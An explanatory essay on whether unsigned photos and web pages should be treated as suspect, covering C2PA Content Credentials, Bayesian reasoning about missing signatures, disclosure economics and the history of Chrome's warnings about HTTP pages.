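# When unsigned content starts to be treated as suspect

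## What a signature proves and what its absence leaves open

A digital signature is a small piece of data that accompanies a file, message or web connection and lets the recipient's software check which key holder vouched for the item and whether it has changed since. Websites have long used signatures to prove their identity to browsers, and mail services use them to check where a message came from. Since 2021 a coalition of technology and media companies has been extending the practice to photographs, video, audio and documents. As more genuine items carry signatures, there is more reason to doubt an item without one. Whether that doubt is fair depends on why the signature is missing, which can't be determined from the unsigned file alone.

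The Canadian broadcaster CBC illustrated a story on violence around a Mexican election with a photograph that carries CBC's signature. *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers*, a page from the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, links to it. An editor who loads the photograph into a checking tool finds CBC's name and confirmation that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. If a bystander had photographed the same event on an ordinary phone and sent the picture to a newsroom, the tool would find no such data. Both pictures may be honest, and the bystander may have stood closer. A New York Times editor who needs a phone picture from the scene will probably have to overlook the missing data, because the person who took it was not using an app that adds it, according to *Content Credentials (Probably) Won't Save Photojournalism*, an article on the photography site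 Fstoppers.

### Keys, certificates and trust lists

To sign files, a signer first uses a program to generate a pair of long numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. To sign a photograph, the signer's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel does, and uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. Nobody can make a signature that passes this check without the private key, so the system is reliable only if the signer keeps that key safe. A signed media file stores the hash in a record called the manifest, along with statements about which device or program made the file, how it was later edited, and whether an AI model generated any of it. The signature also covers these statements.

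A public key doesn't identify its owner, so a certificate links the two. It is a statement that the key belongs to a particular company, web domain or product, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that vets applicants. Readers also need a reason to trust the authority, so the makers of browsers, mail programs and media viewers rely on a trust list of authorities whose certificates their software accepts. Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one early, for instance if the key is stolen. A dated stamp from a separate time-stamping service lets a signature outlast its certificate.

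Programs and their users can choose different signers to trust. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification for signed media, a viewer must include the coalition's own list of trusted authorities when it checks certificates issued for this purpose. It should also let users add other authorities, and it may keep an "address book" of individual signers the user has chosen to trust. The same file can therefore count as trusted in one program and as coming from an unknown signer in another.

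Three systems use these parts on a large scale. HTTPS, the secure form of the protocol that carries web pages, requires a site to prove with a certificate that it controls the domain in the address bar, and encrypts the traffic. Email authentication lets a receiving mail service check whether a message came from the domain it names, partly by using a signature that the sending domain adds. Content Credentials is the main open standard for attaching signed provenance to media files, meaning information about where a file came from and how it was changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes the standard. C2PA (2025) notes that its certificates are the same type as those used for HTTPS, but it keeps a separate trust list because vouching for media differs from vouching for websites.

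### Four results of a check

A signature check on a media file has four possible results: the signature is valid and its signer is on the trust list, the signature is valid but its signer is not on the list, the signature fails the check, or the file has no signature.

A valid signature from a listed signer shows who signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the content is true. IPTC (2026), one of the standard's backers, tells news organisations that credentials do not certify factual accuracy, and its list of verified news publishers involves no judgement on the quality or truth of what they publish. A photographer can stage a scene, and an editor can put a false caption under an untouched picture. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach credentials to AI-generated content, and an AI-generated image can pass every test because its record correctly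 identifies it as AI-made.

The party vouching for a file may also be wrong. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by a privacy research group, recounts how a media company announced a video-verification process that used Content Credentials and later issued a correction because a social media user had misleadingly edited the "verified" video to include parts of an older, unrelated one. Such an error doesn't invalidate the signature, since the company did vouch for the file. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Tencent, adds that a signed history can be valid and still omit the event in dispute.

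The signer's name can also be misleading. In January 2024 the coalition removed "identified humans" from its core standard, and the signer is now normally a device or software, so a trusted signature may mean only that a picture came from a certain make of camera. A publisher that wants its own name on a picture adds a separate identity statement, signed with a second certificate. The name on the screen is often that of whoever exported the file, who may not be the rights owner, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions*.

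A valid signature from an unlisted signer proves as firmly as one from a listed signer that the file has not changed since signing, but it does not prove who signed it. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and a certificate in any name, so the name is weak evidence until the reader confirms the key another way, such as by calling the photographer. Honest signers can be unlisted too. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) warns buyers of a queue for the assessment programme that the coalition opened in June 2025, and notes that some makers only assert for themselves that their products meet the standard.

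How software describes an unlisted signer matters. World Privacy Forum reproduces an example from the display guidance for version 2.0 of the standard, in which the same "invalid" mark covered both malicious tampering and a signature from an untrusted party. It also cites an electoral researcher who had described the use of signed media on an observation mission and expected warnings of "unknown" origin to confuse people and cause distrust. C2PA's later display guidance separates the two cases. For an otherwise sound record from an unlisted signer, C2PA now suggests the wording "The identity of the signer can't be verified", which is accurate and doesn't imply wrongdoing.

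A broken signature is one that is present but fails its check. It can fail because the picture differs from the one that the signer's software hashed, because part of the record has changed, or because the certificate had expired when the signer used it. The specification lists dozens of failure codes, most of which don't indicate motive. C2PA expects innocent breaks to be frequent until far more platforms support the standard. Its example is a photograph that a camera signs and the owner then edits lightly in a program that doesn't support credentials. The hash check fails just as it would if someone had pasted a different face into the picture. When a record is too damaged for software to interpret, C2PA recommends either showing a short notice that there is a problem or hiding the record from viewers, which makes a broken signature look like no signature.

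A file's validation status can also change while its pixels stay the same. IPTC's sample page includes a second CBC image, from a story about Hindu nationalists and mosques in India, whose older certificate does not validate, although CBC is still a real broadcaster. In slides for IPTC, Quinn (2025) describes a similar change across the whole system. The coalition has frozen its interim trust list, the certificates on it will expire, and viewing software is to start showing signatures made under it separately from those on the official list. Material signed in that period stays valid, but only against the older list.

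According to the deployment guidance, "No Content Credentials found" means either that the maker did not use a conforming tool or that the credentials were lost during handling. Neither explanation shows whether the picture is genuine. IPTC says the system cannot identify AI-generated content that carries no credentials. Most people would not see a signature even if there were one. IPTC notes that browsers and websites do not show credentials by default, so apart from on a few sites such as LinkedIn, a reader needs a browser plug-in or a checking tool to see them.

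### Why a signature may be missing

The simplest reason a bystander's content may be unsigned is that their phone or app can't sign it. Some phones do sign content, including Google's Pixel range. Access to signing can also depend on money and status. World Privacy Forum found that one camera maker planned to offer it only to select media outlets, through a separate upgrade licence.

Others could sign but choose not to. The standard is opt-in, and a signed record may include the place, time and device, which gives someone who photographs police violence or a rigged vote count a reason not to sign. The World Privacy Forum cites an election specialist who warned of persecution through metadata that can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. IPTC quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly of Getty Images, as saying that content can't be both completely anonymous and verified as authentic.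 He suggests that a trusted intermediary, such as a news organisation, check the source privately and add its own signature to the picture. This helps only sources who can find such an organisation and are willing to be known to it.

Signed data can be stripped from a file before it reaches the viewer, even when the file's maker did everything right. Taking a screenshot removes the data, as does re-saving the file in a program that discards metadata, and social platforms that resize pictures routinely remove or corrupt it. LinkedIn displays a credentials badge on signed images but serves image files without the credentials, so a reader who saves a copy gets an unsigned picture. IPTC describes the data as "removable by design", arguing that many legitimate tools drop metadata and that forcing it to persist could harm compatibility and users' control. Invisible watermarks or a search for matching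 images in a database can sometimes recover a lost record, but both methods can miss real matches and return false ones. Websites largely avoid this problem because a web server proves its identity on every visit, whereas a photograph's signature has to survive each copy.

A reader's screenshot of CBC's signed photograph carries no signature, just like the bystander's picture. A forgery can also lack one, because someone who fabricates a scene can leave it unsigned, and someone who uses an image generator that labels its output can remove the label by taking a screenshot. No test of a single file can distinguish these histories, so how much a reader can infer from a missing signature depends on how common each history is among the files in circulation.

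### Three meanings of "suspect"

When people say that unsigned content is "treated as suspect", they may mean a reader's belief, an interface's warning or a system's refusal.

A reader who learns that a signature is missing makes a private judgment and trusts the content somewhat less. The coalition's deployment guidance recommends this response when it advises people to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously", which applies the same advice to a bystander's unsigned picture and a tampered one. IPTC hopes the absence of credentials will eventually be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy, and it expects audiences to grow suspicious of material without provenance as provenance signals become common.

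World Privacy Forum argues that the design already treats unsigned content as suspect, and that the lack of a signed record is "an indication of untrustworthiness". But its main example is a file that does have a record, from an untrusted signer. Under the specification, checking software logs an unlisted signer as a failure, but when a new file incorporates an older one that has no record, it logs the gap only as information. The advice to readers and what viewer programs display are stronger evidence for the group's concern.

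An interface warns when it shows a mark or message to everyone who sees an item. The coalition's display guidance reserves warnings for records that fail some part of the check. It also cautions that if a site labels some images as AI-generated, viewers may assume the unlabelled ones are real. An interface that doesn't mark unsigned pictures can therefore make people more likely to believe they are real, which is the opposite of a warning's effect.

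Refusal takes the decision away from the reader, as when a mail service rejects a message, a browser will not open a page, or a platform turns down an upload. Warning, demoting and refusing are all forms of enforcement, and each needs better grounds than a private doubt does. Jia and colleagues argue that what someone may reasonably do with evidence about synthetic media depends on how uncertain the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do, so a detector's score can justify a closer look and still be far too weak for a public accusation. A missing signature calls for the same caution. If an editor doubts the bystander's photograph, that doubt leads only to a phone call. A warning under the published picture discourages every reader from trusting it, including those who would have been right to. If the newsroom's upload system refuses unsigned files, the editor never sees the picture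 and has no reason to call.

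## How much a missing signature should change a belief

Whether the missing signature should count against the bystander's photograph depends on how often forged pictures arrive unsigned and how often genuine ones do. If the two rates are equal, the editor learns nothing from the missing signature. But if nearly every forgery is unsigned and hardly any genuine picture is, a missing signature is strong evidence of forgery.

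Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, turns this comparison into a number. It is easiest to use with odds. If 1% of the pictures a newsroom receives are forged, the odds of forgery before anyone checks for a signature are 1 to 99. The editor multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the picture is forged than if it is genuine. Let a be the honest signing rate, the share of genuine items that reach the viewer with a valid signature, and let f be the forger signing rate, the share of forged items that reach the viewer with a valid signature presenting them as genuine. Genuine items then arrive without one at a rate of 1 − a, and forged items at a rate of 1 − f, so:

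likelihood ratio of absence = (1 − f) / (1 − a)

The formula does not cover broken signatures, which are a different observation and need their own ratio. When the ratio for a missing signature is 1, finding no signature should not change anyone's belief. Milgrom (1981) calls such an observation neutral news in *Good News and Bad News*.

### From 0.2% to 99%

If no forger ever obtains a valid signature, f is zero and the ratio is 1/(1 − a). The table gives this ratio for six values of a. All six are illustrative, because nobody has measured the honest signing rate for pictures in general. The lowest is close to the share of news images with Content Credentials in a July 2026 crawl, reported in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). The next three come from a 2014 *Proposal* to mark web pages without HTTPS as non-secure, in which Chrome's security team suggested 65%, 75% and 85% secure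 traffic as possible triggers for successive changes to the browser. The highest two come from a reply by Monica Chew (2014) of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, who said the insecure share should be below 5%, and preferably below 1%, before a browser showed warnings.

| Honest signing rate (a) | Ratio if no forgery is signed (f = 0) | Chance that an unsigned item is genuine, if 1% of all items are forged and f = 0 | Ratio if half of forgeries are signed (f = 50%) |
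|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.0 | 99% | 0.5 |
| 65% | 2.9 | 97% | 1.4 |
| 75% | 4 | 96% | 2 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 94% | 3.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 83% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Counting items shows where the third column comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are forged and 9,900 are genuine. If 95% of the genuine ones and none of the forgeries are signed, the unsigned pile holds 495 genuine pictures and 100 forged ones, so about five in six unsigned pictures are genuine. If 99% of the genuine ones are signed, the pile holds 99 genuine pictures and 100 forged ones, so an unsigned picture is about as likely to be real as fake.

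That conclusion depends on how common forgeries are. If one picture in five from some source is forged, the prior odds of forgery are 1 to 4. The same ratio of 20 raises them to 5 to 1, so five in six of that source's unsigned pictures would be forgeries.

The ratio grows slowly and then very fast as a rises, because it depends on how rare honest unsigned items are. Raising a from almost nothing to 75% multiplies the ratio by four, and raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. Small errors in measuring a therefore matter most at the top of the range. For example, an analyst who puts a at 97% when it is 95% will use a ratio of 33 instead of 20.

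*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a record of Content Credentials as evidence when present and "silent when absent". That is accurate while a, the share of genuine content that is signed, is well under 1%, but it would be badly wrong at 95%.

### Forgeries that carry signatures or AI labels

If half of all forgeries arrive with a valid signature that presents them as genuine, the ratio halves at every level of adoption. At a = 95%, there are 495 genuine and 50 forged pictures without a signature, so about 10 in 11 unsigned pictures are genuine. At 99%, about two in three are. A valid signature also becomes weaker evidence that a picture is genuine. At a = 95%, the 9,455 signed pictures include 50 forgeries, or about 0.5%, compared with 1% of all pictures, so a signature at most halves the risk of forgery.

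When genuine items and forgeries are signed at the same rate (f = a), the ratio is exactly 1 and a missing signature is not evidence either way, however widespread signing has become. For example, if 90% of genuine items and 90% of forgeries are signed, an unsigned item is no more suspicious than a signed one. If forgers sign more often than honest senders do, a missing signature is mild evidence that the item is genuine.

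AI labels push the ratio in the same direction. A forgery that still carries its generator's AI label is not unsigned, so it leaves the pile. If d is the AI-label rate, the share of forged items that reach the viewer with a credential saying they are AI-generated, the formula becomes:

likelihood ratio of absence = (1 − d − f) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.2%, d = 30% and f = 0, again as illustrative inputs, the ratio is about 0.7. Of 100 forgeries among 10,000 pictures, 30 carry an AI label and 70 do not, while almost all the genuine pictures are unsigned. About 0.7% of the unsigned pictures are forged, against 1% of all pictures, so a missing signature makes a picture slightly more likely to be genuine. A missing signature is evidence of forgery only when a is larger than d and f together. With d at 30%, more than 30% of genuine pictures would have to be signed before a missing signature gave any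 ground for suspicion.

The closest measurement to the 30% comes from an October 2025 audit by Indicator, a publication on digital deception, which put 516 AI-made posts on five platforms and found that the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Indicator's second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found in March 2026 that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI items, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. In the formula, those rates give ratios of about 0.3 and 0.9. The generator matters as well. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the audit that came from OpenAI's models. AI Forensics, a research group, examined AI images already circulating in search results and found labels on about half of those on TikTok and 23% of those on Instagram, though the Instagram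 figure is based on only 13 posts.

None of these figures measures d for deliberate forgeries. Indicator's auditors used well-known generators and didn't try to hide that they had, and a platform's label may rest on something other than a credential. Indicator also notes that bad actors use tools that do not mark their output. For pictures made to deceive, d is probably well below 30%, which would put the ratio closer to 1. The value of d also varies by type of forgery, since a joke image that strangers later share as news may still have its label, whereas a fabricated scene from a propaganda office will not.

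### One ratio for everyone

The formula gives the right answer for a group of items only if a is that group's own signing rate. Suppose 95% of all genuine pictures are signed, but only 20% of genuine pictures from people with cheap or old phones are. For that group the ratio is 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. An editor who applies the general ratio of 20 to an unsigned picture from this group overstates the evidence sixteenfold. If 1% of the group's pictures are forged, the editor would put the chance of forgery at about 17%, when it is a little over 1%.

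High overall adoption can hide such a group. If it produces 2% of all genuine pictures, everyone else needs to sign only about 96.5% of theirs for the total to reach 95%. Yet the group would produce nearly a third of the unsigned genuine pictures, and so face nearly a third of the false alarms.

Forgers can pretend to belong to the group, and if many do, a larger share of the pictures attributed to it will be forged. That is a reason to raise the prior odds of forgery for those pictures by as much as the evidence on past forgeries supports, but it doesn't justify using a ratio of 20, because honest members of the group still send four in five of their pictures unsigned.

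Age works the same way. No camera signed photographs in 1990, so a will stay close to zero for genuine pictures from that year, since archives will sign only a few of them later. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on evidence before the International Criminal Court, holds that missing provenance signals are "ordinarily neutral rather than evidence of fabrication", especially in older, reposted or conflict-zone material. It also holds that a missing credential cannot be fatal to evidence that witnesses, victims or journalists collect on ordinary devices. At today's signing rates, the formula gives the same answer for nearly any picture. If signing becomes common elsewhere, the paper's position will still hold for war zones and old archives, where a will rise more slowly, but not for a picture said to come straight from a new phone that signs everything.

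Declared signers, the group of sources that have publicly said they sign everything they send, sign at a far higher rate than average. If 99.9% of the files a broadcaster delivers directly to newsrooms arrive with a valid signature, the likelihood ratio for an unsigned file delivered in its name is 1,000, even if hardly anyone else signs. A copy of the same file that has passed through a social network belongs to a different group, because the network may have removed the signature.

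Browser makers have met both difficulties. In the 2014 discussion of Chrome's proposal, Chris Palmer (2014) of Google reported that about 58% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS, while Chew's figure for the test version of Firefox was 33%. Those shares would give ratios of 2.4 and 1.5 for supposedly the same web. Chew later concluded that the two browsers were probably counting page loads differently. Chrome also treats some groups separately. According to Chromium's *Ask-before-HTTP adoption guide*, it shows no warning for local network addresses or for names such as "staging.local", which are not unique, so no public certificate authority can vouch for who holds them.

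### Deciding whether to act

A probability does not settle what to do. An editor, a platform or a mail service that acts on an unsigned item will sometimes hit a genuine one, and one that does nothing will sometimes let a forgery through. The expected cost of acting is the chance that the item is genuine multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of doing nothing is the chance that it is forged multiplied by the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when:

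odds of forgery > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

Multiplying the prior odds that a picture is forged by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. If wrongly refusing a genuine picture does as much harm as publishing a fake, refusal makes sense only when the updated odds exceed 1, meaning the picture is more likely forged than not. If publishing a fake is ten times worse, updated odds of 1 to 10 are enough to justify refusal.

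The rule shows why an editor needs so little evidence of forgery to justify a telephone call. Suppose that publishing a forgery would harm a newsroom as much as making 200 calls to photographers. The editor should then call whenever the odds of forgery exceed 1 to 200. If 1% of incoming pictures are forged, the odds are already 1 to 99 before anyone looks for a signature, so the editor should check every picture. A missing signature doesn't change that decision, but a valid signature from a photographer the newsroom knows might make the call unnecessary.

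Combining the rule with the formula for the ratio shows how often honest content must be signed before a missing signature alone can justify a refusal or a public warning. The next table assumes that no forgery carries a signature or an AI label.

| Share of items that are forged | A miss is ten times worse than a false alarm | Both are equally bad | A false alarm is ten times worse than a miss |
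|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 89.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | act even if nobody signs | 88.9% | 98.9% |

The required rate runs from zero to 99.99%, so the arithmetic gives no single adoption threshold. A mail service that receives many forged bank messages and a museum that receives almost no fakes could see the same signing rate and rightly reach opposite decisions. The required rate is higher when some forgeries are signed. If f is 50%, a system that faces 1% forgeries and equal costs needs 99.5% honest signing instead of 99%. The threshold also changes over time, because forgers have more to gain from a signature as signing becomes normal.

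The harm from false alarms is harder to estimate than the rates, and much of the 2014 argument over browser warnings was about that harm. Chew thought that frequent warnings teach people to ignore them, so each false alarm makes real ones less effective, and that a passive mark on 42% of page views would change nothing. Peter Kasting (2014) of Google answered that this reasoning applied to pop-ups and full-page blocks, which a browser should show only when something is almost certainly wrong, but not to a small passive mark. Adrienne Porter Felt, also of the Chrome team, had shared Chew's worry but came to think the risk was small. Felt argued that people were already ignoring insecure pages because browsers showed no mark at all, and at worst would go on doing so.

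A browser can correctly label a page sent without HTTPS "not secure" without any estimate of how many such pages are forged, because even an honest page is open to tampering on the way. A similar label on an unsigned photograph would be correct only if it meant no more than that the origin is unknown. If it also suggested forgery, the base rate and the likelihood ratio would determine how often it misled. At 95% adoption with 1% forgeries, it would mislead on about five out of every six pictures that carried it.

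### Why silence is sometimes bad news

The formula takes as given how often honest senders sign. Economists have studied what determines this rate by asking when someone with good news would keep quiet. Their results support the intuition that an honest sender would have signed, but only under strict conditions.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, may write a minimum number on the label, and cannot lie. If the label is blank, a buyer can reason that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. If the label says "at least six", the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. Every seller except the one with the worst box gains by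 revealing a little more than the seller just below, so all of them end up revealing everything, and buyers take silence to mean the lowest possible quality.

Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesperson who may withhold facts but not misstate them, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". In both models the buyer reasons from the seller's motives, and Grossman stresses that this requires no experience with the seller. If the argument carried over to signatures, readers could distrust unsigned pictures from the first day, without knowing how many honest people sign. Every honest sender would then sign, so a would be 100%, f would be zero, and an unsigned item would certainly be a forgery.

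One of the conditions is that disclosure costs nothing. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, managers reveal only news above a certain threshold, and the threshold rises with the cost, as Richarson (2001) summarises in *Discretionary Disclosure*. If every number of apples in Grossman's boxes is equally likely and a label costs as much as ten apples, the threshold is 20 apples. Sellers with more than that buy a label and sellers with fewer don't, so an unlabelled box holds ten apples on average and sells for the price of ten. A seller with 15 apples would net the price of only five after paying for a label, so he stays silent. Silence is still bad news, but it no longer means an empty box. Zhu's slides on the model, *Verrecchia (1983)*, note that if the cost falls over time, the threshold falls with it, and silence then becomes a worse sign.

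The burden of signing a photograph differs from person to person, unlike the price of the label in Verrecchia's model. It is heaviest for someone whom the signed record could expose, and that person's picture may be genuine. When this burden varies more than the quality of the pictures does, a missing signature is mostly evidence of a heavy burden.

Another condition is that the buyer knows the seller has something to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One of Dye's explanations is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Grossman's boxes can show the size of this effect if labels are free but only some sellers own a scale, so that the rest cannot prove what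 their boxes hold. If half the sellers can label their boxes, a rational buyer values an unlabelled box at about 41 apples, while the average box holds 50. The value falls to about 24 if nine in ten can, and to about nine if 99 in 100 can. Bystanders whose phones cannot sign are like sellers without a scale. The fewer of them there are, the more suspect the same pictures look.

Milgrom's result depends on the same condition. The buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggests dropping this assumption by making the number of facts the seller holds random and hidden, but does not analyze that case. He does analyze what happens when the buyer can absorb only a few of the seller's facts. The seller reports the best ones, and the buyer infers only that the rest are no better, a much milder conclusion than assuming the worst.

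In all these models, silence is the sender's choice, or at least reflects what the sender had to offer. Stripping breaks that link, since a photographer can sign every picture and still have it reach the viewer unsigned. For the viewer, this resembles Dye's case, because the photographer looks the same as someone who had nothing to disclose. For the photographer it is worse, because signing more will not help, and the incentive that drives Grossman's sellers to reveal everything disappears if the signature is removed before the picture reaches the viewer.

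The rule against lying also fails. Grossman's seller cannot write "at least ten" on a box of six, but a forger may get a valid signature on a false picture, for instance by photographing a screen with a camera that signs. Whether forgers will bother depends on how the effort compares with the gain. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) models a label for human-made goods and finds that it separates them from AI-made ones only if the premium buyers pay for the label is more than an honest producer spends to earn it and less than a cheat spends to fake it. For signatures, the equivalent of the premium is the extra belief that a signed picture gets. A bystander who gains nothing from being believed has little reason to take even a little trouble over signing, while a forger who stands to gain a lot may go to a lot of trouble.

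Creators sometimes have an incentive to leave AI-generated content unlabelled. In the model of *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), viewers discount content labelled as AI-generated and punish creators whom the platform catches hiding it. A creator who expects to escape detection therefore does better by not labelling the content, unlike the apple seller, who gets a higher price with an honest label. Labels that a generator attaches automatically avoid this problem only if the creator leaves them on, and creators who mean to deceive have the strongest reason to remove them.

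## How browsers came to warn about sites without HTTPS

In 2014 no major browser warned users about pages loaded without HTTPS. In October 2026 Google's browser, Chrome, began asking every user's permission before opening such a page on the public web. Google published HTTPS adoption figures at most of the steps in between, so there is an unusually full record of how common this kind of signing was when software makers began warning users that it was missing.

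### What HTTPS protects and why HTTP had no mark

Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* (2018) explains that anyone on the network can read a page sent over plain HTTP and change it before it reaches the reader. HTTPS guards against both. Chris Palmer, the Chrome engineer who posted the 2014 *Proposal*, described the gain as a cut in the number of parties a reader has to trust. With HTTPS, a reader has to trust only the site's operator, rather than the operator and every network on the route. HTTPS doesn't show that the operator is honest, and phishing sites can get certificates too.

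Companies were already tampering with web pages. *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, a page by the security team of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, links to reports that Comcast was inserting its own advertisements into pages on its Wi-Fi network and that Verizon was attaching a tracking code to its customers' traffic.

Browsers originally treated HTTP as the normal case. They showed a padlock on HTTPS pages and a neutral symbol or none on HTTP pages. If a site's HTTPS failed, for example because its certificate had expired, visitors saw a full-page warning, but a site that had never used HTTPS looked normal. The Chrome team pointed out that the only time browsers never warned users was when there was no chance of security. That helped attackers, because leaving HTTPS out drew less attention than faking it badly.

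People replying to the proposal disagreed about whether broken HTTPS is worse than no HTTPS, and the same question arises for a broken signature and a missing one on a photograph. A Google employee found broken HTTPS more troubling because users expect security from it, whereas nobody expects any from HTTP. Sigbjørn Vik of Opera, another browser maker, thought broken HTTPS was the lesser problem. A site whose certificate expired yesterday still encrypts its traffic, and a browser that has seen the same certificate there for two years has some reason to accept it. Felt then said that Chrome would show the same mark in the address bar for both, but would show a full-page warning only for broken HTTPS. Vik objected that the full-page warning gives site owners a reason not to attempt HTTPS at all. Palmer had already argued for keeping it because a browser must not send a user's stored login data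 to an impostor.

### The 2014 thresholds and the replies

Palmer posted the proposal on 12 December 2014. Browser makers could phase in the change on fixed dates or as secure traffic reached certain levels. In the team's example, once secure traffic passed 65%, browsers would mark HTTP pages as "dubious", as they did HTTPS pages with small faults such as an image loaded without encryption. Above 75%, they would mark HTTP pages as non-secure, like broken HTTPS. Above 85%, they would stop marking secure pages, so only the few remaining insecure pages would carry a mark.

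When a colleague at Mozilla asked how to set these levels, Palmer called them "numbers that I kind of made up" and invited suggestions. The team also left open what to count, which makes a large difference. Chromium Blog (2016) reported in November that desktop users of Chrome loaded just over half of their pages over HTTPS but spent two-thirds of their time on HTTPS pages. The web had therefore already passed the 65% level by time spent, but was well short of it by pages loaded.

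The starting level of HTTPS use was also uncertain. Palmer's figure for Chrome was 58%, but *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 30–45% across platforms for 2015. The later figures leave out jumps within a single page, a difference in counting that Chew had suspected. By those figures, the web was at least 20 points below the lowest threshold when Palmer proposed it, not seven.

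Under Chew's limit, browsers would not warn about HTTP pages until 95%, or preferably 99%, of pages used HTTPS. Chew worried that people would learn to ignore frequent warnings, and objected that readers could not fix the problem themselves. The New York Times, for example, at the time redirected visitors who asked for HTTPS back to HTTP, so its readers would have seen the warning on every visit. Chew preferred to put pressure on site owners, by listing those of the million most visited sites that lacked HTTPS on a public "wall of shame" and by ranking sites without HTTPS lower in search results.

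Palmer replied that critics could not complain both that people would miss the mark and that it would warn them too often. But the two complaints are compatible, because Chew's point was that people stop noticing a mark when it appears too often. Palmer's better reply was that the mark would also reach site owners, who could fix the fault and might fear that their visitors would ask about it.

Gervase Markham of Mozilla liked adoption thresholds but wanted all browsers to use the same ones, because a user who saw a warning in Chrome and none in Firefox might conclude that Chrome was the problem. Vik preferred dates, because nothing would happen if each step had to wait for a level of adoption that the web could reach only after that step. In practice the Chrome team combined the two methods, watching adoption and then announcing each change between four months and a year ahead.

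Small site owners were divided. One, whose site had about 100,000 visitors a month, had already switched to HTTPS and had spent nearly all the time tracking down a few items that still loaded over HTTP. That owner supported the proposal despite doubting that the switch would pay for itself. Another expected warnings to drive visitors away from simple sites that gained little from encryption. Someone else asked why a static page about a company should need a certificate. Domenic Denicola, a participant in the thread, answered that without one, others could rewrite the page to say bad things about the company. Palmer added that a browser cannot distinguish a page about religion or health from one about cute cats, so it should report how the page was delivered and let people judge whether that matters.

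Alex Gaynor, who supported the plan, asked whether Chrome would one day show a full-page warning before HTTP sites. Palmer said the team had no such plan, and doubted it would be a good idea even when a huge share of page views were secure.

### From password pages to every HTTP page

For each change in Chrome, the table shows the share of page loads that used HTTPS at about that time and the closest step in the 2014 proposal. Google's figures for these shares come from Chrome users who agree to send usage statistics.

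| Date | Change in Chrome | HTTPS share of page loads | Closest step in the 2014 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | "Not secure" on HTTP pages that ask for a password or card number | Just over 50% on desktop (September 2016) | "Dubious" mark on all HTTP pages, 65% |
| October 2017 | Same mark when someone types into an HTTP page, and on all HTTP pages in incognito mode | 64% on Android, 67% on Windows, over 75% on Mac and ChromeOS | "Dubious" mark on all HTTP pages, 65% |
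| July 2018 | Same mark on every HTTP page | 76% on Android, 85% on ChromeOS | "Non-secure" mark on all HTTP pages, 75% |
| September 2018 | No more "Secure" label on HTTPS pages | 76% on Android, 85% on ChromeOS (July) | Secure pages unmarked, 85% |
| 2022 | Optional setting that asks before opening an HTTP site | Over 90% on all platforms except Linux | None |
| October 2026 | The same question for all users by default, on public sites only | Public sites only: nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac (October 2025) | None |

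In *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016), Emily Schechter, a product manager on the Chrome security team, announced four months ahead that Chrome would start warning in January 2017 about pages without HTTPS that ask for passwords or card numbers. She chose these pages because that information is especially sensitive. The decision rule for acting on a missing signature also supports starting with them, because a warning makes sense at a lower level of adoption where a miss does more harm. Chrome began warning on these pages when only about half of desktop page loads were secure.

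Google's *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* (2017) applied the same reasoning to anything a visitor types into a page and to incognito mode, where people expect more privacy than HTTP can provide. By October 2017, HTTPS adoption had reached the lowest of the 2014 thresholds on most platforms. Schechter's *Say “yes” to HTTPS* (2017) gave the shares for Android, Mac and ChromeOS, and SecurityWeek's *Over 60% of Sites Loaded via Chrome Use HTTPS, Says Google* gave the share for Windows.

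In February 2018, Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) set July as the date for marking every HTTP page "not secure". HTTPS then protected over 78% of Chrome traffic on ChromeOS and Mac, but only over 68% on Android and Windows, the two largest groups of users, which was short of the 75% in Palmer's proposal. iTnews' *Chrome will mark all HTTP sites 'not secure' from July* quotes Schechter as saying that by July "the balance will be tipped enough". *HTTPS or bust* (2018), from the network services company Cloudflare, reported that 69.7% of Firefox page loads used HTTPS in February and forecast 74.8% for July. In July, the share of Chrome traffic on Android reached 76%, so Google acted at a level close to the threshold Palmer had invented.

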